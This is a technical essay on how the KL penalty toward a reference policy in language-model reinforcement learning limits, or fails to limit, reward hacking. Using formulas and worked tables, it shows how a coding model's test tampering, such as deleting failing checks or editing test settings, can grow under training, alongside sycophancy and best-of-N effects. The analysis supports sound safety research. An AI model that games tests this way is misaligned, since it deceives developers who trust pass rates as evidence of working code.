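# When the reference policy itself places probability on exploitative behavior

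## What is a reference policy, and what is the penalty for leaving it meant to prevent?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use it on large language models after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example responses. The score almost never measures exactly what the developers want, so hard training on it can produce outputs that score well but are useless. To guard against this, developers commonly keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, called the reference policy, and subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the trained model's behavior departs from that of the copy.

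In this field, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of text. Given one prompt, the model can produce many responses, some often and some almost never, and the penalty applies to those probabilities.

Suppose a coding model receives a faulty program, a file of automated tests and the instruction to make the tests pass. It can edit any file. A script then runs the tests and returns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes this reward, which is a proxy reward because the tests imperfectly measure the true objective, a working program. The model can earn the reward by fixing the program or by deleting the failing check from the test file. The script returns 1 in both cases, so training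 on its score alone reinforces both. Deleting the check is an exploit, meaning a response that earns high proxy reward without serving the true objective. This kind of exploit is called test tampering. Reward hacking is the learning or use of exploits.

### The penalized objective

The usual training objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the proxy reward, π the policy in training and π₀ the reference. The first term is the expected reward, an average over responses that π itself produces. For the coding model it is simply the share of attempts after which the tests pass.

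The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)

To estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy, one draws many responses from the trained policy, divides each response's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A response that training has made ten times as probable contributes 2.3 nats each time it is drawn, and one whose probability has not changed contributes nothing.

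The penalty coefficient β converts nats into reward. Korbak and colleagues explain that β determines how much reward is needed to justify a given distance from the reference, so a larger β penalizes the same departure more heavily. In practice, the penalty is calculated for each token (a word or a piece of one). According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on human preferences commonly gives the score once, at the end of the response, but penalizes each token in proportion to the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained policy and the reference assign to it.

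KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its two arguments matters. The penalty uses reverse KL, which averages over what the trained policy produces. Reverse KL therefore penalizes the policy heavily for often doing what the reference seldom does, but does not penalize it for losing valid responses that the reference would have given. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilizing reinforcement learning, makes both points.

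Suppose the coding model's reference policy edits the tests in a fraction q of its attempts, and training produces a policy that always edits them, in the same mix of ways. The divergence is then log(1/q), which is 13.8 nats when q is one in a million, 6.9 when it is one in a thousand, and 2.3 when it is one in ten. With β at 0.1, the penalties are 1.38, 0.69 and 0.23, against a reward that can never exceed 1. The trained behavior is equally bad in all three cases, and the penalties differ only because the reference does. Cha and Cho (2025) point out in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that the penalty on a response becomes infinite if the reference never produces it.

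The penalty also helps keep the model's responses varied, which is a separate purpose from preventing exploits. Korbak and colleagues show that maximizing expected reward alone drives a language model to put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on a handful of them if there are ties, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. As evidence that this collapse happens in practice, they cite loss of fluency and diversity in translation, summarization and code generation. With the penalty, the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponentiated reward, which keeps much of the original variety.

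The penalty's two functions, keeping text fluent and preventing tampering, are easy to confuse. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the usual signs that optimization has gone too far: repeated text, sudden changes of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in badly wrong answers. Most of these are easy to spot. But a deleted test is a short, tidy, grammatical edit, so a penalized model's fluent writing is poor evidence that the penalty has kept it from tampering.

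### Which model serves as the reference

In training on human preferences, the reference is nearly always the SFT model that training starts from. Cha and Cho call this the de facto standard and name InstructGPT (an early instruction-following model from OpenAI) and Claude as large deployments that used it. They also describe a second default, a smaller model distilled from a larger one, meaning it was trained to reproduce the larger model's outputs. Developers choose it because it is cheap and available. Cha and Cho complain that researchers have studied in great detail how to regularize toward the reference but have seldom asked which model it should be.

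The reference policy can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning itself, as Lambert mentions. The experiments in *ARMOR* use the best checkpoint found so far, after which performance had begun to decline. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) allows the reference to be a moving average of the policy's recent versions. Some experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) train from scratch, so they have no earlier model to use as a reference. Their penalty measures distance from a snapshot of the policy that generated the current batch of training data.

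A penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy limits how far the trained policy can move from it over the whole of training. If the reference is updated along the way, the penalty limits only how far the policy moves between updates, and the total change has no limit. If an exploit has become common by the time of an update, the new reference includes it, and the next stage of training starts from there.

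Even a fixed reference policy can be the product of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open language models, describes training a reasoning model by SFT, then by direct preference optimization (which fits the model to pairs of preferred and rejected responses), and then by reinforcement learning. It reports larger gains from reinforcement learning after preference optimization than directly after SFT. A model trained this way starts reinforcement learning with whatever habits the two earlier stages gave it.

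### Preferences, verifiers and a disappearing penalty

How much the penalty matters in current training depends on where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still include a KL penalty.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier decides whether a response earns the reward. The verifier is typically a program that compares a final answer with a known solution or, as with the coding model, runs tests. The most common RLVR algorithm, GRPO, scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, put the KL penalty directly into its loss. Developers have since weakened it or taken it out:

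- DAPO, a 2025 modification of GRPO for long reasoning, has no penalty. The reason, as *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives it, is that divergence from the initial model is acceptable in this kind of training.
- The developers of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the term in their objective and varied its strength by domain. They found that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results.
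- *Euston* (2026), a project to train an 8-billion-parameter model out of agreeing with false mathematical statements, used a coefficient of 0.001 and described it as leaving substantial freedom to move away from the reference.
- By 2026, reports Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, the developers of GLM-5 had removed the penalty to speed up learning, and the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 had neither a penalty nor a reference.

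To see how weak 0.001 is, take the policy that always tampers when its reference did so once in a thousand attempts. Its 6.9 nats would cost about 0.007 of a reward of 1. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group of samples, so this is a guide to size and no more.)

Developers have had good reasons for dropping the KL penalty. Lambert reports that when he and his colleagues trained TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and their final recipe set β to zero. They were mainly trying to limit the numerical gap that can open, in long tasks with many tool calls, between the model that generates the samples and the model that receives the updates. Newer methods restrict that gap, which stabilizes the updates but does not hold the finished model near any earlier one. *Target Policy Optimization* reports that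 GRPO collapsed on tasks with sparse rewards when the KL term was removed, but that term tied the policy to its own recent snapshot. The result therefore supports small steps and has little bearing on whether to stay near an SFT model.

The change also reflects a belief, which Lambert holds, that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. This is plausible for a program that checks a number against an answer key, because there is no reward model to exploit, and *Euston* gives this reason for using a simple reward. It is much less convincing for the coding model, whose verifier relies on a file that the model can edit.

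The earlier model still matters when the penalty is removed. It is then better called a starting policy than a reference, but training still draws its first samples from it and can only reinforce what it samples. Lambert also presents evidence that, even without a KL term, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions closer to where it started, among the many that score well.

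### The case for staying close

The best argument for the penalty is that people have reason to trust a proxy reward, whether hand-written or learned, only on behavior that is common under the reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that a designer who writes a reward function has some ordinary range of behavior in mind and picks a measure that tracks the true objective within it. In RLHF, the reward model is fitted to people's comparisons of responses sampled from the SFT model. If it generalizes at all, it will be most accurate on the kind of text the SFT model tends to write.

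Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which serves as the reference policy. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy.

In their traffic example, a few simulated autonomous cars drive among a larger number of human drivers. The designers want short commutes for everyone, so they reward average speed. This is sensible for ordinary driving, and when the researchers ran a base policy built on a standard model of human driving, higher average speed did go with shorter commutes. But optimizing average speed produced autonomous cars that block the highway on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway flows freely, which raises the average, while the cars on the ramp wait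 indefinitely. The researchers note that human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. The base policy therefore almost never enters the situations where the exploit occurs, and nobody had grounds for trusting average speed in them.

If exploits generally lie in such places, a penalty for going there can discourage them without developers having to know in advance what they will be. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, RLHF and a toy world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The figures below are median true rewards, and higher is better. The KL column gives results for a penalty on the policy's choice of actions, the kind used in RLHF.

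| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 |
| Tomato world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell far below that of the base policy every time. With one, this collapse did not occur in any of the five settings, although in the pandemic and insulin settings the policy did no better than the base policy. Results were often better when the penalty was a chi-squared divergence over the situations a policy reaches, and the researchers prove a bound for this penalty. However, the table shows results for the best penalty strength in each setting, judged by true reward, which a developer who has only the proxy cannot observe. The result is also limited because most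 of the high-scoring failures were behavior that the base policies were very unlikely to show.

Some further evidence from RLHF suggests that the location of the reference policy matters, as well as the strength of the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of letting a policy move further from its starting point during training. One keeps the original reference and lowers the penalty strength β in steps, and the other resets the reference to the policy reached so far. In theory, both lead to the same optimum at each step, provided the earlier steps have converged. The resets did better in the experiments, and the paper attributes this to the penalty keeping the policy near a region where the reward model had already proved accurate.

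The penalty can discourage exploits only if the reference policy gives them almost no probability, because it measures how unusual a response is under the reference, not how good it is. The same mechanism can therefore do harm. Cha and Cho show that when a distilled reference has lost some rare but desirable behavior, the penalty makes that behavior harder to recover, just as it would obstruct an exploit.

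*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that closeness to the reference limits how much the probability of a hack can change, so it implies a small probability of hacking only if the reference's own probability is small. If a reference tampers with the tests in one attempt out of twenty, a coding model that stays very close to it will tamper about as often, and the penalty will stay small. Ordinary checks on the proxy may not give much warning either, since passing tests and working code can still go together in the great majority of the reference's attempts.

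## What does training under the penalty do to an exploit the reference rarely produces?

An exploit may be much rarer in the reference than one attempt in twenty. For example, the reference policy might tamper with the tests once in a thousand attempts. We can calculate whether the penalty would keep tampering rare, because a simple formula gives the policy that maximizes the penalized objective.

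### The exponential tilt

Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The optimal policy is then

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), which grows with the reward. It then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is called an exponential tilt of the reference.

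The proof takes a few lines. Take any policy π and write out its KL divergence from π*. By the formula, log π*(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting this gives

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − E[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side is the penalized objective. On the right, β · log Z does not depend on π, and the divergence KL(π ‖ π*) is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. So only π* maximizes the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this form of the proof for any β above zero and any reward with an upper limit.

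Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. A rare exploit is then like a hypothesis with a low prior, which enough evidence can overcome unless the prior is zero.

The formula describes only an ideal optimum. Its proof allows the policy to be any probability distribution and assumes that the objective is fully maximized. Real training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, and as Dymetman notes, the network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution. The formula is still the right place to start, because it separates the policy that is optimal under the objective from the one a particular algorithm reaches.

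### The odds between two responses

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible text. But it cancels when one divides the optimal probability of response a by that of response b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

At the optimum, the odds between two responses equal their odds under the reference multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training image generators, states this rule as a proposition. The rule also holds between groups of responses if all the responses within each group earn the same reward.

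Suppose the coding model faces a task so hard that no honest attempt passes. The reference policy tampers once in a thousand attempts. Tampering earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of tampering, 1 to 999, by exp(1/β).

| β | Multiplier on the odds | Probability of tampering at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.73% |
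| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.145 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

At β = 1, the penalty keeps tampering to less than three times its original rate. But halving β squares the multiplier, exp(1/β), so tampering rises from about one attempt in eight at β = 0.2 to nearly all attempts at β = 0.1. It passes one half where exp(1/β) equals 999, at β = 1/ln 999, or about 0.145.

The exploit never gets all of the probability when β is positive. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling training with a noisy verifier as a differential equation. In that model, even a tiny penalty prevents total collapse onto bad responses, but training can settle arbitrarily close to collapse if β is small enough.

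### An exploit that scores higher than honest work

Tampering gained one point of reward in this example, but only the ratio of the reward difference to β matters. Suppose the script returned the share of tests passed, and every honest attempt passed eight tests in ten. Tampering would then earn 0.2 more than an honest attempt, and at β = 0.02 its probability would again reach 96%.

The proxy can have very little error on the reference's own responses even when the optimal policy produces mostly exploits. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple model with one good output, worth 0, and a set of bad outputs, each worth −1. The proxy mistakenly scores the bad outputs above the good one. If it scores them higher by 1 and the reference produces a bad output once in a thousand times, the proxy's mean squared error over the reference's outputs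 is only 0.004. Yet the optimal policy produces bad outputs more than half the time once β falls below 0.145.

The same researchers calculated the tilt for a real language model, Qwen3.8-27B, which answered trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer. They allowed only two responses, the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute the optimum directly from the model's probabilities. The proxy was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. At β = 0.25, the tilt raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

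If every question had started at 3.1% and the judge had given the wrong answer a full extra point, the odds rule would have predicted about 64%. Uneven starting probabilities would explain at least part of the gap, because the tilt adds little error on questions where the reference is almost never wrong or already nearly always wrong. The experiment applied the formula to realistic probabilities but involved no training against the judge, so it didn't test whether an optimizer would reach the error rate the formula predicts.

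### An exploit that scores the same as honest success

If the verifier only runs the tests, a repair and a deleted test earn the same reward. Their reward difference is zero and exp(0) is 1, so the odds of repairing versus tampering are the same as under the reference policy at every β. Training changes only the odds of each against failure.

The exploit share is the fraction of rewarded responses that are exploits, and the exploit rate is the fraction of all responses that are exploits. The optimal policy has the same exploit share as the reference, but its exploit rate can be far higher. On both tasks in the table below, the reference tampers once in a thousand attempts. It repairs the program honestly once in a hundred attempts on the moderate task and once in a million on the hard one.

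| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | Limit as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate task: attempts that pass | 1.1% | 2.9% | 62% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Moderate task: exploit rate | 0.1% | 0.27% | 5.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Hard task: attempts that pass | 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% | 100% |
| Hard task: exploit rate | 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% | 99.9% |

On the moderate task, the exploit share stays at 9.1%, but tampering becomes about ninety times as common. Honest repairs rise just as steeply, from 1% to 91% of attempts, so the training does some good. On the hard task, nearly all of the gain in pass rate comes from tampering. The pass rate approaches 100% on both tasks, so a developer who watches only that figure would miss the difference.

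As β goes to zero, the optimum becomes the reference with the rejected responses filtered out. Sampling from the reference and discarding whatever the verifier rejects would produce the same distribution without any training. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) showed this for RLVR in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, and Dymetman later proved a stronger form of the convergence. The proportions are preserved even without taking the limit. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states, as an already known result, that the exploit share on each prompt equals the reference's for every positive β.

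A vanishing penalty differs from no penalty. If β is exactly zero, every policy that always passes gets the maximum score, whether it repairs every program or deletes every test. Dymetman points out that the objective then does not distinguish among them. Any positive penalty, however small, favors the always-passing policy closest to the reference, which is the filtered one. A very weak penalty therefore determines the mixture of repairs and deletions but does almost nothing to limit their combined probability. For recipes that drop the penalty, the formula does not determine even the mixture.

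The result holds for each prompt separately, but Li and colleagues warn that the share of exploits pooled over many prompts can change. Suppose the reference repairs the program in 50% of its attempts at an easy task and tampers in 1%. On a difficult task, it repairs the program in 0.01% of attempts and tampers in 0.1%. Over the two tasks together, exploits make up 2% of the passing attempts. At the limit, every attempt at both tasks passes, and exploits make up 46% of them.

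The shares on the two tasks are still 2% and 91%, but the difficult task, which contributed almost none of the reference's passes, now contributes half. In the small arithmetic environment that Li and colleagues built, pure filtering raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points, so they report per-prompt figures.

A single β also affects tasks differently. By Dymetman's calculation, reaching a 90% pass rate takes a β of 0.23 if the reference passes one time in ten, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. At 0.23, a task that the reference passes once in a thousand attempts would reach only about 7%. A moderate penalty therefore limits the pass rate on tasks the reference very rarely passes. This gives some protection when most of those passes are exploits, but it also holds back honest success.

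Preserving the reference's odds also preserves its biases. When two images earn equal rewards, the one the reference rarely produces stays relatively rare at the optimum, which He and colleagues regard as a failure. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with equal verifiable rewards or a weak penalty, the optimum tends to concentrate on a single region of high-scoring responses. On the hard coding task, that region is tampering, because the reference earns the reward almost entirely by tampering.

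### An exploit that scores less than honest success

Suppose now that a repair earns 1, tampering by deleting the test earns 0.5, and a failure earns 0. The optimal policy divides the reference's odds of tampering against repair by exp(0.5/β), so tampering disappears as β goes to zero. If the reference makes an honest repair in 1% of attempts, lowering β to 0.1 is already enough to reduce tampering from 0.1% of attempts to 0.07%.

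When honest repairs start at one in a million, tampering becomes common before it disappears:

| β | Tampering | Honest repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 2% |
| 0.072 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 95% |

Tampering gets a higher reward than failure, so a moderate tilt toward reward makes it more common. Honest repairs get a higher reward still, but they start out a thousand times rarer than tampering and need a stronger tilt to overtake it. A developer who raises β from 0.05 to 0.072 as a precaution weakens the tilt and would make tampering about eight times as common.

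The effect of training also depends on whether the verifier catches exploits at random or always misses one kind. The objective uses the average reward, so a check that catches half of all tampered attempts at random has the same effect as a reward of 0.5. But if the check catches every edit to the test file and misses every change to the settings that decide which tests run, an attempt that changes the settings earns the full reward, and its odds against an honest repair stay the same as under the reference.

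### One early choice

If the reference tampers once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always tampers has a KL divergence from the reference of at least 6.9 nats. Dymetman derives such a minimum for any set of responses, and the policy that achieves it is the reference restricted to that set. A policy that also changes the mix of exploits has a larger divergence. If there were fifty equally common ways to tamper and the policy always used the same one, the divergence would increase by ln 50, or 3.9 nats.

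A policy that tampers only some of the time diverges much less from the reference. By Dymetman's formula, the divergence is 2.8 nats for tampering in half of all attempts and 0.37 nats for tampering in one attempt out of ten, which is a hundred times the reference's rate. The 6.9 nats for tampering every time also explain why the policy switches between mostly tampering and mostly not tampering near β = 0.145. At that coefficient, the penalty for 6.9 nats is one unit of reward, which is all that tampering can earn.

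The length of the response does not enter the calculation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that, for a model that produces its output step by step, the total divergence equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Suppose a coding agent begins by opening either the source file or the test file. Its reference opens the test file first once in a thousand attempts, and always goes on to tamper when it does. A new policy always opens the test file first, then behaves exactly as the reference would after that start. Its divergence from the reference is 6.9 nats at the first step and zero afterwards, whether the attempt takes 20 tokens or 20,000.

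Always tampering adds only about 0.0003 nats of divergence per token when spread over 20,000 tokens, which would be easy to miss on a chart of average divergence. A harmless change of writing style that added 0.001 nats per token would total 20 nats over the same attempt, nearly three times the divergence from always tampering. An exploit that required ten separate choices, each with a reference probability of one in ten, would add 23 nats. The penalty therefore does little to prevent an exploit that depends on one unlikely decision, because the reference policy is already likely to complete the remaining steps.

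### Selecting the best of many samples

Best-of-N selection can also favor exploits, without any training. It draws N responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. If an exploit with reference probability p outscores everything else, selection returns it whenever it appears among the samples. The chance that none of the N samples is the exploit is (1 − p)^N, so selection returns it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an exploit that the reference produces once in a thousand responses, this probability is 1% with 10 samples, 9.5% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000.

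Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the general formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Best-of-N multiplies a response's reference probability by N · U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the reference's responses that score no higher. Summing this weight over the top-scoring fraction p of responses gives 1 − (1 − p)^N again. They stress that the formula is exact for best-of-N, whereas the tilt describes an idealized optimum. They also prove a covariance theorem that shows when the tilt makes a behavior such as sycophancy more common.

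Best-of-N depends only on how the responses rank. If tampering scored 0.01 above an honest repair, a tilt at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of tampering relative to repair by only 1.1, but best-of-N would choose tampering whenever it appeared among the samples. If the two score the same and ties are broken at random, the exploit share stays at the reference's level, as it does under the penalty. On the moderate task, the best of 100 samples passes 67% of the time, and 6% of all selections are exploits.

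If tampering ranks below repair but above failure, selection returns a tampered attempt when the samples include one but no repair. On the hard task, this happens 63% of the time with 1,000 samples. One would need nearly 700,000 samples for an even chance of drawing an honest repair.

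## How much protection does the penalty still give?

The exponential tilt and best-of-N each describe one policy, and real training may reach a different one. A guarantee has to cover every policy within a given distance of the reference, whatever algorithm produced it.

The penalty gives its strongest guarantee against responses that have zero probability under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues note that these responses stay impossible under every policy at a finite divergence from the reference, because the penalty on them is infinite. This seldom helps with language models, because their output layer gives every token positive probability. Zero probabilities occur only if developers remove certain tokens or tools from what the model can sample.

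### What a divergence budget allows

To bound everything else, sort the responses to a prompt into exploits and non-exploits. Let p be the reference's total probability of an exploit and q the trained policy's. The KL divergence then splits exactly into three parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = d(q, p) + q · KL(within exploits) + (1 − q) · KL(within non-exploits)

d(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

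The last two parts compare the mix of responses inside each group under the two policies. Neither can be negative, so if the total divergence is at most D, then d(q, p) is also at most D. The largest q satisfying this inequality is the most exploitation that D allows. A policy can reach this limit by keeping the reference's mix inside each group and changing only the groups' total probabilities, so no tighter limit follows from D and p alone.

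| Reference's exploit probability | D = 0.1 nats | D = 1 nat | D = 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 17% | 56% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26% |

With a divergence budget of 1 nat, cutting the exploit's probability p under the reference policy from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum permitted exploit rate only from 22% to 9.5%. The divergence needed for an exploit rate of q is roughly q · ln(1/p), less a correction of at most 0.69 nats, and the thousandfold cut only doubles ln(1/p), from 6.9 to 13.8. Keeping q below 1% with the same budget would require a p of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Reducing the budget is much more effective. A budget of 0.1 nats limits the one-in-a-thousand exploit to a rate of 3.7%.

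Developers usually set β, though, and D follows from it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives a limit on D for gradient flow, an idealized form of training that follows the exact gradient continuously. The penalized objective never falls along this path. If training starts at the reference, where the penalty is zero, the gain in reward must always be at least as large as the penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, this gives

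D ≤ (1 − initial acceptance rate)/β

On a task where the reference passes once in a thousand attempts, the limit is about 1 nat at β = 1, about 10 nats at β = 0.1 and about 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. Ten nats are enough for a policy to always produce an exploit that the reference produces once in 22,000 attempts. The guarantee therefore gives almost no protection at the weak coefficients common in RLVR.

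The paper uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the exploit probability can change by at most √(D/2). This allows a rise of up to 71 percentage points at 1 nat and rules nothing out at 2 nats or more. The two-group bound is tighter, but both bounds give worst cases rather than forecasts. If the reference policy tampers in one of every thousand attempts, the optimal policy at β = 1 tampers in 0.27% of attempts and lies only 0.001 nats from the reference. The 22% figure is the worst case for a policy known only to lie within 1 nat of the reference.

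### Distance and direction

The penalty does not determine which responses gain probability. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, it limits how much the policy changes but does not determine whether the policy moves toward correctness.

The proof uses two labelings of the responses that the verifier accepts. The first labels some of them correct and the rest exploits, and the second swaps the two groups. The verifier's rewards and the reference policy are the same under both labelings, so penalized training produces the same sequence of policies. Whenever exploits become rarer under the first labeling, correct responses become rarer under the second. Therefore no method that uses only the policy, the reference and the verifier's feedback can guarantee under both labelings that exploits become rarer and correct responses don't. Logging more of the training run doesn't help, because the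 logs would be identical too.

This result is about guarantees, so a penalty may still work well on a particular task. According to the paper, further knowledge can also rule out one of the labelings. For example, someone who knows that nearly all of the reference's accepted responses are correct can reject the swapped labeling. The usual argument for the penalty depends on this knowledge, but a developer whose reference often exploits the verifier doesn't have it.

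The penalty can even reduce correctness. Suppose the verifier accepts two responses, one correct and one wrong, and the current policy favors the correct one more strongly than the reference does. Both earn the same reward, so only the penalty has an effect, moving probability back to the wrong response. The paper shows this for a penalty on the ratio between the two probabilities, but a KL penalty has the same effect here.

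The researchers illustrated the limit on guarantees in a small simulation that penalized the size of the reward gradient instead of KL divergence. No penalty strength they tried produced an update that, under both labelings, reduced exploits without losing correct responses. They ran no such test with a KL penalty, and their language-model runs set the KL coefficient to zero. Those runs illustrate the value of information about correctness. On a small digit-replacement task, the starting policy was correct 30.5% of the time, and training that also used true labels for a quarter of the accepted responses raised this to 95.2%.

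### KL, chi-squared and total variation

The weak dependence on p comes from the logarithm in KL divergence, and other measures of distance do without it. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. If responses are grouped into exploits and non-exploits, the chi-squared divergence is at least (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and the total variation distance is at least |q − p|. The table shows the minimum distance at which a policy can exploit in half its attempts.

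| Reference's exploit probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 249 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 250,000 | 0.50 |

The three measures have different units, so the table is best read down each column. Between the last two rows, the exploit becomes a thousand times rarer in the reference policy. This adds 3.5 nats to the KL divergence, multiplies the chi-squared divergence by a thousand and leaves total variation almost unchanged. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same contrast for single responses, where the KL penalty rises linearly with the logarithm of the probability ratio and the chi-squared penalty rises exponentially.

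A chi-squared budget therefore benefits more from a clean reference. With a budget of 1, an exploit with probability one in a thousand under the reference can rise to at most 3.3%, and an exploit with probability one in a million to at most 0.1%. But an exploit that the reference produces once in twenty attempts can still reach 27%.

Total variation has the opposite weakness. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a limit on total variation is the only constraint, the policy that maximizes expected reward raises the probability of only reward-maximizing actions. This holds even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person. Moving a tenth of the probability to an action the person would never take produces a total variation of 0.1, the same as moving it to a common action, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite. This matters when the reward-maximizing action is harmful, which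 is the case the penalty is meant to handle. A very tight limit would still restrain exploitation, because the exploit rate cannot exceed p plus the limit. But a limit of 0.001 would also prevent the rate of honest success from rising by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### A guarantee measured from the reference

The chi-squared divergence also appears in the main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, which concerns the true reward directly. Let R be the true reward, R̃ the proxy and J(π, R) the average true reward of policy π. Let r be the correlation between R and R̃ over the situations and actions that the reference visits, and σ the standard deviation of each reward there. Then

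[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)]/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)]/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }

The theorem assumes that r is positive and that the policy never does anything the reference gives zero probability. Its χ² divergence compares how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there (its occupancy measure). For a model that gives one response to one prompt, this is the χ² divergence between the two policies' distributions of responses.

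The distinction matters for agents that act over many steps. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its choices, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that, in general, almost none of the penalties based only on the choice of actions can support a comparable bound.

The theorem gives a recommended penalty strength of σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²), applied to the square root of χ². A developer can measure σ_R̃ but has to estimate r, because r depends on the unobserved true reward. The theorem identifies policies that provably improve on the reference, but there may not be any.

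Most importantly for a flawed reference, the left side measures improvement over the reference's own true reward, J(π₀, R). Suppose the coding model's reference repairs the program in 50% of its attempts, tampers in 5% and fails in 45%. A repair has a true reward of 1 and any other outcome has 0, which makes r about 0.90. A policy that always passes the tests, with repairs and tampering in the same ratio as the reference, repairs the program in 91% of attempts and tampers in 9%. The theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.29, and the actual gain is 0.41, so the guarantee holds even though tampering has nearly doubled.

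The reference can be much worse than this. If it repairs the program in 10% of its attempts and tampers in 40%, r is 0.33 and the theorem still applies. A policy that always passes, and keeps the same ratio of repairs to tampering, tampers in 80% of its attempts. Its true reward has doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2, so by the researchers' definition no reward hacking has occurred. In this setting, r is positive however common tampering is, as long as the reference makes some repairs, all of them pass and some other attempts fail. This result depends on treating tampering as no worse than failure. If tampering had a true reward of −1, r would be negative in this second example and the theorem would not apply.

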